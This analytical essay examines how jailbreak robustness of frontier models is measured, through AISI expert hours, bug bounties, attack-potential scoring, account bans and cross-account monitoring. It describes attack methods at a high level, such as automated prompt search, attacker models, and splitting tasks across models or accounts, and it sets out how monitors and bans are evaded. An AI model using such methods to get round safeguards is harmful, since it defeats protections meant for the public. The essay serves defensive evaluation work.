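AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The fortyfold rise in expert time over six months comes from tests of two systems on requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the earlier system took 10 minutes of expert time with a publicly known attack, while the later one took more than 7 hours and required the expert to invent a new attack.

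AISI doesn't name the two systems or their developers, so they may come from different companies, although a government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the rise as happening "between model generations", which sounds like successive versions of one product. Davies, who leads the red team, says the latest models from different providers could take from about 30 minutes to 5 hours to jailbreak. Some of the fortyfold difference could therefore come from differences between companies rather than six months of progress.

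Times vary almost as much within a single model. Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm, a 30-fold difference. Developers sometimes add monitoring that covers only one subject, and AISI notes that a category with few harmless uses may be easier to block without hindering ordinary users. The hours measured in one domain are therefore weak evidence of a model's resistance in others.

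The times published in 2026 are for cyber misuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-turn agentic tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, so the six hours apply to the earlier version. A configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

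Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave a vaguer figure. AISI tested the model in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards after each one. The testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Other 2026 results are failures to find a jailbreak, which are hard to interpret without knowing how long the testers tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria, but does not report how many hours they spent. The criteria were also demanding, because a jailbreak had to get past OpenAI's policies and leave the model able to do the task well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes breaking its cyber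 safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* quotes the company as saying that more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing produced no universal jailbreak.

### What an expert hour contains

Time is a "pretty rough metric", as Davies puts it, partly because it leaves out what an expert already knows, such as the public attack behind the 10-minute result. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop an attack like the one on the later system. OpenAI's private testers return for successive launches, so they already know how the company classifies harmful requests and which approaches are worth trying.

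A red team's growing experience can also distort comparisons over time. Davies says attackers develop more sophisticated methods whenever defenders make progress. If AISI's experts improved in the six months between the two systems, an attacker of constant skill would have seen a rise of more than fortyfold. This effect would at least partly offset the possible difference between companies, and the published figures can't separate the two.

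Automated search makes it unclear which hours to count. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a system until it complied. Someone who starts a search in the evening and reads the results in the morning might record one hour of work, or thirteen if they include the time the search ran.

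OpenAI reports some of its computing separately. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU hours on Nvidia's A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. The best jailbreak from the search solved 10 per cent of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with the safeguards running, and none after further fixes.

These figures can't be used to convert expert hours into GPU hours. AISI kept finding jailbreaks in the same model, but that doesn't show that a few expert hours achieve more than 700,000 GPU hours, because the experts may have run automated searches of their own and the safeguards changed between tests.

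Developers also give testers information that an outsider wouldn't have. For GPT-5.6, AISI could see the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and the classifiers' labels in real time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar help, including classifier scores, descriptions of known weaknesses and, at critical times, daily contact with the company's staff. Anthropic also supplied versions of its models with no safeguards, so testers could develop an attack on those first and then adapt it to stronger defences.

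This help makes sense when the goal is to find weaknesses quickly, but it also means that an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer than the published time.

Two invented teams show how much a shared figure can hide. Both report that they broke the same system in six expert hours.

| | Manual team | Hybrid team |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time reported | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Earlier work on an attack tool | none | 1,920 hours (three people for four months) |
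| Unattended computing | none | 6,000 GPU hours over ten nights |
| Access | ordinary account | classifier labels, policy wording, no bans |

At $100 an hour, the manual team's attack cost $600. The hybrid team also spent $600 on its six hours of work, plus $12,000 on computing at $2 per GPU hour. If it uses the tool on 20 targets, each target's share of the development cost is $9,600, bringing the attack's total cost to $22,200, or 37 times the manual team's. If the tool works on only this target, the total is $204,600, or 341 times as much as the manual attack. Neither total includes the hybrid team's special access, which an ordinary attacker couldn't simply buy.

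### How computer security rates attackers

Evaluators of other security products have long had to compare attacks that use different mixtures of time, skill and equipment. The Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying products such as smart cards and firewalls. Its evaluation manual, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2017), rates each attack by adding up points for five factors. The total, called the attack potential, measures the effort an attacker would need.

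| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to one day 0; one week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three months 10; four months 13; five months 15; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
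| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Restricted knowledge is information the developer shares with outside organisations under a confidentiality agreement. Only particular teams inside the company have sensitive knowledge, and only a few individuals have critical knowledge.

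The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of the product the attack uses up. A moderate window means less than a month of access and fewer than 100 copies. For an AI service, accounts lost to bans could replace copies in this measure.

A total below 10 means an attacker with Basic potential could carry out the attack. The higher bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more).

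The table below rates the attacks by the two invented teams and by a later attacker who gets the hybrid team's finished tool for free. The ratings assume that anyone running the tool on the live service would lose several dozen accounts, and that the tool works without inside information.

| Factor | Manual team | Hybrid team | Attacker given the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (one day) | 15 (four and a half months) | 2 (two weeks) |
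| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) | 3 (restricted) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 1 (easy) | 4 (moderate) | 4 (moderate) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 4 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) |
| Total | 7, Basic | 32, Beyond High | 13, Enhanced-Basic |

The two attacks that each took "six expert hours" fall into the lowest and highest bands. Releasing the tool then lowers the hybrid attack's score by 19 points, although the target has not changed.

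Some of these scores depend on judgement. An evaluator could treat the hybrid team's tool as bespoke equipment, worth 7 points, and count only the two-week attack as elapsed time. The total would then be 22, which is High rather than Beyond High. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*, a companion guide, handles this better by scoring the first discovery of an attack separately from repeating it. Those two scores correspond closely to the effort needed to develop an attack and the effort needed to run it.

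The manual also accounts for attackers substituting one resource for another. If an attack could use either more expertise or more time, the evaluator scores both versions and keeps the lower total. The same rule would suit hybrid attacks, where the attacker can choose whichever division of work between people and programs takes the least effort.

The time scale is too coarse for language models, though. Anything up to a day scores zero, so AISI's 10-minute and 7-hour attacks would get the same score for time. They might still differ in expertise, with 3 points for applying a public attack and 6 for inventing a new one. The longer attack would then score only three points more despite taking about 40 times as long, and if nothing else differed, both would stay in the Basic band.

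### Learning, standard attacks and new attacks

Points help compare attackers, but they don't show how the chance of success changes as someone keeps working. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) studied this in *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior*. In their experiment, pairs of students at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden attacked a network of Unix computers and recorded the working time they spent on each breach.

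Jonsson and Olovsson divided the attack process into three phases. In the first, attackers are learning about the system and rarely succeed. In the second, they try standard attacks that others have worked out, and breaches come much faster. In the third, they have run out of standard attacks and have to invent new ones, and successes become rare again.

In the standard phase, the times between breaches roughly followed an exponential distribution. If the average time between breaches is *m* hours, the chance of getting through the next *t* hours without one is

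$$e^{-t/m}.$$

Under this formula, a pair that has worked for ten hours since its last breach is no closer to the next one than a pair that has just succeeded. Engineers use the same model for equipment that fails at a constant rate, and Jonsson and Olovsson suggested that other methods from reliability engineering might work for security too.

The division into phases probably applies to jailbreaks too. AISI broke the earlier system with a standard attack and needed a new one for the later system, so the fortyfold rise is between two different phases. Expert time may hardly change while a developer blocks one known attack after another, because the expert can use any that still works. It then jumps when the last of them fails, and may fall sharply if somebody publishes a new attack that works. Red-teamers who return for every launch also skip much of the learning phase that a newcomer would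 have to go through.

Whether the exponential distribution carries over is less clear, but it shows how imprecise a single measurement can be. If the time to a universal jailbreak followed this distribution, one result of 7 hours would be consistent with an average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours, at 95 per cent confidence. The times for two equally strong systems, each tested once, would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5 per cent of the time. AISI reports one time for each system, so the ratio alone is only modest evidence of improvement. The need for a new attack is better evidence, since it suggests that the known ones had stopped working.

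The comparison with jailbreaking is limited because the students' task was different. They could collect many breaches of different kinds, which gave the researchers many breach times to analyse. A test for universal jailbreaks often ends at the first success, and the developer may change the safeguards before anyone tries again. Jonsson and Olovsson also found the exponential pattern only for standard attacks, whereas the best-defended models now tend to require new attacks.

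### When the skill comes from an AI model

The Common Criteria treats expertise as something the attacker has, but an attacker can now get some of it from a language model. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested how much a model can supply. They removed the safety training from 22 open models and had them attack 29 target models, in more than 600 pairings. The attacking model wrote prompts and revised them based on the target's replies. The attacks used four published methods that imitate human red-teamers, with up to 25 attempts per request, and the researchers kept the best method's result for each pair.

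More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. If the attacker scores *a* and the target scores *t*, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target is ahead. For a typical target, the fitted success rate is

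$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.73\,\delta - 0.79)}}.$$

The researchers used this curve to forecast how often human attackers would succeed, assuming that a human red-teamer would score 89.8 per cent on the exam. According to the curve, that person would succeed on about 64 per cent of requests against a model that scores 80 per cent, 31 per cent against a model with the same score as the red-teamer, and 11 per cent against a model that scores 95 per cent.

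AISI's results give reason to doubt the forecast, since its experts still found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours. An exam score is a poor measure of a person's skill at attacking. People also reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge, whereas their automated attacks started from scratch on each request. AISI's experts had inside information and were not limited to 25 attempts.

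The two groups also disagree about whether more capable models are harder to break. In Panfilov and colleagues' data, the target model's exam score explained 83 per cent of the variation in how easily the attacks broke it. AISI looked at attacks by people in a public competition and found that a different measure of capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness.

The difference in attackers could account for much of this. The best attacking model scored about 62 per cent on the exam, so the strongest targets scored well above every attacker in the study. Human competitors may not have faced such a gap. Panfilov and colleagues also excluded four early Llama models from their 83 per cent figure because those models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably due to heavy safety training. That fits AISI's view that robustness depends mostly on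 how much effort the developer puts into defences.

If the curve is even roughly right for automated attackers, an expert-hours figure will go out of date as attackers improve, even if the target stays the same. Suppose a deployed model scores 85 per cent and the best freely available attacker scores 62 per cent. The curve predicts success on 5 per cent of requests. If someone releases an open model that scores 80 per cent, the prediction rises to 20 per cent. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears.

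Their curve may also fail to account for models trained specifically to attack, which could be far better at it than their exam scores suggest. OpenAI's GPT-Red is one such model, and the company says that such attackers make its testing more effective for the same amount of computing. One measured part of its automated testing of GPT-6 Astra used about 200,000 GPU hours, not counting the attacking models' own computing, but it may have been a harder test than the 700,000 GPU hours spent on GPT-5.6.

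A skilled attacking model would also change the Common Criteria ratings. If anyone could download a model that attacks as well as an expert and run it on ordinary equipment, a layman could carry out the manual team's attack, and the attack's score would fall from 7 points to 1.

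## What bug bounties show about effort

Timed tests measure a few experts chosen by a developer or government. A bug bounty offers prizes to outsiders, so it can collect thousands of hours of attempts from people with very different skills. Developers usually report the outcome as a number of hours without a universal jailbreak. How well that number measures a system's strength depends heavily on the contest's rules and on who took part.

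### How a jailbreak bounty works

Most jailbreak bounties are open only to selected people. For the first bounty on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, run on the platform HackerOne, Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked applicants for a track record and a 150-word plan, and all participants had to keep their findings confidential.

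The developer sets a list of harmful questions and pays for answers to them. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions it answered. They also described the system's design to participants and usually allowed one retry, after telling them which answers had passed. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that answered all ten of its questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten using several prompts.

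Requiring an answer to every question makes the result depend on the hardest ones. In Anthropic's first bounty, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question, but only four answered the hardest. Nine of the 113 reports answered more than six of the ten questions in enough detail, so a few might have passed FAR.AI's looser standard of 75 per cent.

One report seemed to answer all ten, but Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because a bug had let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. They blamed the deployment rather than the classifiers. Excluding the report is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a real attacker could still have used the bug.

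Bug bounties don't track participants' hours, so the organisers have to estimate them. Sharma and colleagues split the usage logs into short blocks of time and counted every block in which a person sent a query. They then adjusted the totals using a survey that paid participants $50 per response, regardless of the hours they reported. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" is based on the cautious, lower end of that interval. They warn that self-reported hours may still make the estimate too high.

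This method works poorly for hybrid attackers because it would count every hour a script spent sending queries overnight but not the afternoon someone spent writing the script.

### What the contests found

No report in the first bounty answered all ten questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Anthropic paid out $95,000 for partial successes and survey responses. Many of the best reports exploited the grading. Some relied on questions reworded until they were nearly harmless, and others on answers that picked up points by being very long. The system was also too strict for real use, because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

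In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a newer version for a week. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues report that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four of them cleared every level, each finishing in the last two days. Only one had a jailbreak that the organisers considered universal. Another was borderline because the participant had to give the model parts of the answer to pass the final question. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

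The demonstration was easier than a real attack because participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, compared four later systems using bounties with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the usual detail.

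| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Time reported by finders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| Exchange classifier, which reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 with full detail | 33 hours on average for high-risk ones |
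| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the high-risk one |

The production system had the fewest vulnerabilities per query, and the paper calls it the most robust of the four, but the counts are too small to be sure. If it were as weak as the two-stage system, 198,000 queries would turn up 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48 per cent of the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would turn up one or none about 12 per cent of the time.

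Before Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, participants in a bug bounty on cyber misuse spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In its system card, Anthropic estimates the hours as "on the order of 1,000" and says they came from a public contest run with Gray Swan, in which people attacked Claude Opus 4.8 behind very similar safeguards. They made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a single task.

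A smaller private contest targeted Fable 5 itself and received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. By the rule of three, the success rate per submission is below about 0.15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reports tests by paid contractors instead of a bounty. One firm spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak.

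OpenAI has published much less about the outcome of its biology bounties. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made its bounty a permanent private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Neither this announcement nor the one from 2025 gives participant numbers, hours or results.

### From hours to a lower limit

A contest that nobody wins can still give a lower bound on the effort needed. Suppose every hour of work has the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, whoever does it, and a success takes *m* hours on average. This exponential model roughly fitted the Chalmers students' standard attacks. Under it, the chance of no success in *T* hours is below 5 per cent when *m* is less than about *T*/3. After 1,000 hours without a success, a tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the average is at least about 333 hours.

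If the contest produces one success, the relevant quantity is the chance of at most one,

$$e^{-T/m}\left(1+\frac{T}{m}\right),$$

which falls below 5 per cent when *m* is less than *T*/4.74. For the public demonstration, with one success in 3,700 hours, the limit is about 780 hours.

| Contest | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Lower limit on average hours per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty | 4,720 | 0 | 1,580 |
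| Public demonstration | 3,700 | 1 | 780 |
| Production system | 1,736 | 0 | 580 |
| Contest before Fable 5 | about 1,000 | 0 | 330 |

The limits decrease down the table because the later contests were shorter, so the decrease is not evidence that the later systems were weaker. The contractor's 74 hours on Fable 5.1 would give a limit of only 25 hours, even though that model may be just as hard to break.

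The one success in the demonstration also doesn't show that its system was weaker than the one in the first bounty. If attackers had the same success rate against both systems and found one jailbreak in total, there would be a 44 per cent chance that they found it in the demonstration.

The limits are also uncertain because their inputs are. Using the low end of the interval for the first bounty's hours cuts its limit from 1,580 to 1,080. Counting the borderline jailbreak in the demonstration as a second success lowers the demonstration's limit from 780 to about 590, and counting all four people who cleared every level lowers it to about 400.

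These figures barely limit how high the average effort per success could be. One success in 3,700 hours is compatible with an average of 70,000 hours, and a contest with no successes sets no upper limit.

### Why an hour isn't a fixed unit

The calculation treats an hour from a beginner as equal to an hour from an expert. Suppose 100 people each spend ten hours on a system. Five are experts who would need 100 hours on average to break it, and the others have no chance. The experts contribute only 50 hours in total, so there is a 61 per cent chance that nobody succeeds. If nobody does, the organisers would report a lower limit of 333 hours, even though an expert would need only 100 on average.

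Anthropic expected Fable 5's cyber safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The contest's limit of 333 hours is almost two weeks of continuous work. Both can be right, since the 333 hours are an average over everyone who entered, while Anthropic's estimate is for top experts.

The bounty on the production system shows a similar difference between the effort of a crowd and that of a successful attacker. Participants spent 1,736 hours in total and found one high-risk vulnerability, but the person who found it reported 30 hours of work. For a company deciding how much to spend on a bounty, the total is the relevant figure. The 30 hours is closer to what a talented attacker would spend, although it is biased downwards because it ignores equally talented people who worked for 30 hours and failed.

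Many participants also repeat each other's work. If each of the 100 people in the example spends eight of their ten hours on the same well-known attacks, the contest contains only about 208 hours of distinct effort, and the lower limit drops from 333 to about 70 hours.

Attackers may also become more likely to succeed as they learn. If the success rate were constant, ten people working for 100 hours each would be as likely to succeed as 100 people working for ten hours each. But finders in the 2026 paper typically reported spending around 30 hours or more, whereas participants in the demonstration spent an average of 11. Even a large group may never reach the point where success becomes likely if each person gives up after a day or two.

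The timing of the demonstration's successes fits this. If people had worked evenly through the week at a constant success rate, the chance of all four finishing in the last two days would be about 0.7 per cent. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, which probably brought in more effort, but even if nobody had worked before then the chance would be only 2.6 per cent. (Participants could have shared hints, in which case the four finishes weren't independent.)

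It is hard to say whether the published limits are too high or too low, because effort depends on what the attacker has already learned. The limits understate the effort for a newcomer, who has to learn the defence first, but they can be far too high for someone with years of practice or a method carried over from the previous bounty.

### What an unclaimed prize means

Prizes affect how much effort a system receives, so they also affect what its survival means. If a success takes *m* hours on average, each hour has a 1/*m* chance of winning a prize *P*. A person who could earn *w* an hour elsewhere has a financial reason to take part only if

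$$m < \frac{P}{w}.$$

For someone whose time is worth $100 an hour, a $25,000 prize is worth pursuing only if success takes fewer than 250 hours. A $50,000 prize raises that limit to 500 hours. An unclaimed $25,000 prize may mean that skilled people judged the system would take more than 250 hours to jailbreak and never started. Their judgment is some evidence that the system is strong, but it is a guess they didn't test.

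Actual payments were well below $100 an hour, at about $20 per estimated hour for Anthropic's first bounty and about $15 for the demonstration. Many participants must have had other motives, such as curiosity, reputation or the hope of winning despite the odds. Those motives may be weaker among professionals who can sell their time.

A prize also attracts less work as the target gets harder. Nobody won a prize in the private contest on Fable 5, and Anthropic continued it as red-teaming paid by the hour, citing the difficulty and the need to keep participants engaged. Hourly pay removes the risk of working for weeks and earning nothing, so it should keep experts involved longer, and it makes their hours much easier to count.

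The payment rules matter too. In the first bounty, an answer earned its full reward if it was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer, and Sharma and colleagues note that participants might have found stronger attacks if they had had a reason to go further. For the later systems, Cunningham and colleagues added a 5 per cent bonus for each especially detailed answer and moved money from narrow attacks to universal ones. A rise in universal jailbreaks after such a change could come from the new incentives rather than a weaker defence.

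Some people who find a jailbreak never claim the developer's bounty. OpenAI's confidentiality rule puts off anyone who wants to publish, including researchers whose careers depend on publishing. A jailbreak for cyberattacks could also be worth more to a criminal than to the developer. Developers also compete with other buyers, such as 0DIN, an independent bounty programme for generative AI, which wrote after Fable 5's launch that it already had 11 jailbreaks that worked on the model. 0DIN has a commercial interest in making that claim, and the jailbreaks in its catalogue need not be universal or unlock anything dangerous.

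OpenAI hasn't explained why it doubled its reward. It may have done so because no one had claimed the prize, or because its models had become more capable, so a jailbreak could do more harm.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Fable 5 became generally available on 9 June 2026. Within days, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described using several AI agents to craft the prompts and said they had obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and what they said was the system prompt, the hidden instructions Anthropic gives the model.

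Anthropic replied that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly every language model, but hadn't disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious misuse. After examining the examples, the company said that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained general information that was already public. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get truly dangerous content.

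Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Refusal training is one of the safeguards, so getting past it could count as a jailbreak in the ordinary sense if the safeguards were meant to block the answer. Anthropic used a narrower test that required getting past the core protections and obtaining meaningful help with a high-risk activity. Revealing the system prompt doesn't count under either definition. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and treats such disclosures as out of scope for its jailbreak reports.

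The factual disagreement is harder to settle. Fable 5 routes flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, which could explain why some outputs came from another model, and screenshots can't show whether an attack works reliably across a domain. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and a review of usage can miss attacks that the company's monitoring doesn't detect. An independent test of Pliny's method on a fixed set of questions would have been much better evidence than either side's account. The public evidence shows that Pliny could wear down the model's refusals, but not that there was a universal jailbreak.

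A universal jailbreak within days of launch wouldn't have contradicted the bounty result. If finding one takes 1,000 hours on average and 5,000 people try for an hour each after launch, they should find about five. A public release can easily draw more attempts in a day than a bounty does in a month.

Another finding led the US government to place export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 12 June. Anthropic suspended both for all users because it couldn't check nationalities in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that researchers at Amazon had flagged a technique for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and that the fix was a single filter against it. Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme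 for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, with a draft scale for rating their severity.

### Attackers the contests missed

The contest before Fable 5 excluded the strongest kind of hybrid attacker. Participants could write their own system prompts and get help from other AI models, but they had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks. They also couldn't rewind a conversation after a block and try a different next step. Anthropic cites both restrictions as reasons for caution.

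Testers outside the contest had more freedom and got further. AISI combined manual and automated methods against Fable 5's safeguards and within a few hours found a jailbreak that worked on single cyber questions. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a whole one. AISI warns that its methods needed a lot of adapting, so these times don't measure how robust the safeguards are. A private firm, Trajectory Labs, used a custom program and repeated attempts to get Opus 4.8, with safeguards on, to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards, and adapting it to the launch version took five days.

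Contest rules can also exclude attacks that split the work between models. Gray Swan's participants could use other models only if the one under test did all the key intellectual work. In the later tests of Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs broke some tasks into harmless-looking requests and, in four sessions, ended up with a working exploit with the help of a weaker model. Anthropic argues that weaker models could probably have done about as well alone. If so, getting around the safeguards gained the attackers little, but showing that requires a comparison with the weaker model working alone, which a rule about which model did the intellectual work doesn't provide.

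API access alone doesn't attract hybrid attackers. The bounties in *Constitutional Classifiers++* gave participants API access, and for the two later systems they didn't have to use up credits. In 569,000 queries, participants found no jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer every question in full detail. According to the paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

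Cost may be part of the reason. The attack tool in the earlier example costs $45,000 to build, which is more than the top prize of $35,000. OpenAI's $50,000 would cover this on average only if the builder had at least a 90 per cent chance of success. A government institute or a criminal group can spread the same cost over many targets, whereas a bounty hunter usually gets paid for one.

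## Account bans, patches and reuse of a found jailbreak

A laboratory test measures the effort of finding a jailbreak when nobody interrupts the search. On a live service, the attacker may lose the account partway through, so the first person to break a system may need more effort than the test found. Later attackers can need much less, because many of them never have to search. They can use a jailbreak that somebody else has published, or a less protected model that can do the same job.

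### What limits and bans add

If a service allowed each account 1,000 requests a day, the AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers would take 660 days on one account. The actual attack ran on accounts exempt from bans. Someone typing 60 requests by hand would not reach the limit. A limit per account only works if accounts are hard to get, which is one reason for identity checks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI restricts the most sensitive cyber capabilities to people and organisations that have verified their identity.

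Bans also affect human and automated attackers unevenly. Automated search uses blocked attempts as feedback, and UK AISI notes that its own attack triggers many flags during the search.

The table illustrates the size of the effect for a hypothetical service that bans an account after 50 flagged requests. In this example, half of the attacker's requests get flagged, a replacement account costs $20, and a person's guidance cuts the search to a tenth of its length. Only the 660,000 queries and the $330 come from the real attack.

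| | Search alone | Search guided by a person | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 66,000 | 60 |
| Flagged requests | 330,000 | 33,000 | 30 |
| Accounts lost | 6,600 | 660 | 0 |
| Cost of new accounts | $132,000 | $13,200 | $0 |
| Cost of queries | $330 | $33 | 3 cents |

Without bans, the person's guidance saves about $300, enough to pay for three hours of work at $100 an hour. Bans raise that saving to about $119,000, or nearly 1,200 hours of work. They therefore encourage a hybrid attacker to use more human thought and fewer queries, but do little to stop a skilled person who needs only a few dozen attempts.

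Real enforcement is more gradual than this. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it, monitor it more closely, block more of its requests, or restrict its access to biology and cyber capabilities. It suspends or bans accounts in more serious cases. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers higher risk and has trained the model to treat flagged users differently. If these measures work, each flagged attempt makes the next one less likely to succeed. A success curve measured on exempt accounts would then overestimate the success of an attacker with an ordinary account.

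Bans also hit innocent users, which limits how strict a developer can be. Anthropic (2025) reports banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. About 35,000 users appealed, and 1,000 of them (3 per cent) got their accounts back. Some wrongly banned users may not have appealed. The totals cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many jailbreakers lost accounts. OpenAI calls account enforcement a coarse tool in areas like cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers send similar requests.

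### Monitoring across accounts

A ban works on one account at a time. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that also compares accounts. It scores how suspicious each request is and groups it with similar requests from other users. When enough suspicious material builds up in a group, the monitor uses a language model to review the related conversations together and decide whether to block the latest request. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99 per cent of traffic.

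The researchers hid attacks on cybersecurity tasks in simulated traffic. With 100 ordinary conversations for each harmful one, their new monitor caught 65.8 per cent of attack campaigns while refusing something in 1.47 per cent of ordinary conversations. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught 55 per cent at the same rate of false alarms. With ten ordinary conversations per harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81 and 87 per cent. Its lead over the standard monitor narrows as ordinary traffic grows very large, and a popular service probably has far more than 100 ordinary conversations for every attack.

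Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. Brown and colleagues were surprised to find that the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks. The red-teamers kept reusing variants of the same attack, and the monitor flagged them more often as related attempts accumulated across sessions, even when they changed user IDs. This kind of monitoring should hinder automated search most, because automated search produces thousands of related attempts. It might also make a popular jailbreak stop working sooner, because many people using the same text produce many similar requests.

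Monitoring has limits when an attacker spreads work across accounts that the service can't link. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude that monitoring then needs support, such as reliable identity checks or a cost for each new account.

### One discovery, many users

Three quantities describe attacker effort when a jailbreak is reused: the effort to find the first working version, the effort each later person spends obtaining and applying it, and the time until the developer's fix stops it working.

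More users lower the average effort per person, just as more targets lower the average cost of an attack tool. If a jailbreak takes 40 hours to find and six minutes to use, the average is 40.1 hours when the finder keeps it private. If 1,000 people use it, including the finder, the average falls to a little over eight minutes. That average is still too high for the other 999 people, who spend six minutes each because the finder has already done the 40 hours of work.

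How long a jailbreak keeps working determines how many people use it. If 50 new people pick it up each day, it reaches 1,000 users in 20 days. A fix after two days would stop it at 100 users, and the effort spent finding it would average half an hour per user. But a fix can't take back answers people already have, so two days may be too long for something like weapon instructions.

The effort needed to keep using a jailbreak also depends on how much the fix covers. If the fix blocks only the exact text and the finder can restore the jailbreak in two hours, the next period of use takes two hours of work instead of 40. The AI Security Institute warns that its own automated attack is a general method, not a single flaw that a developer can patch.

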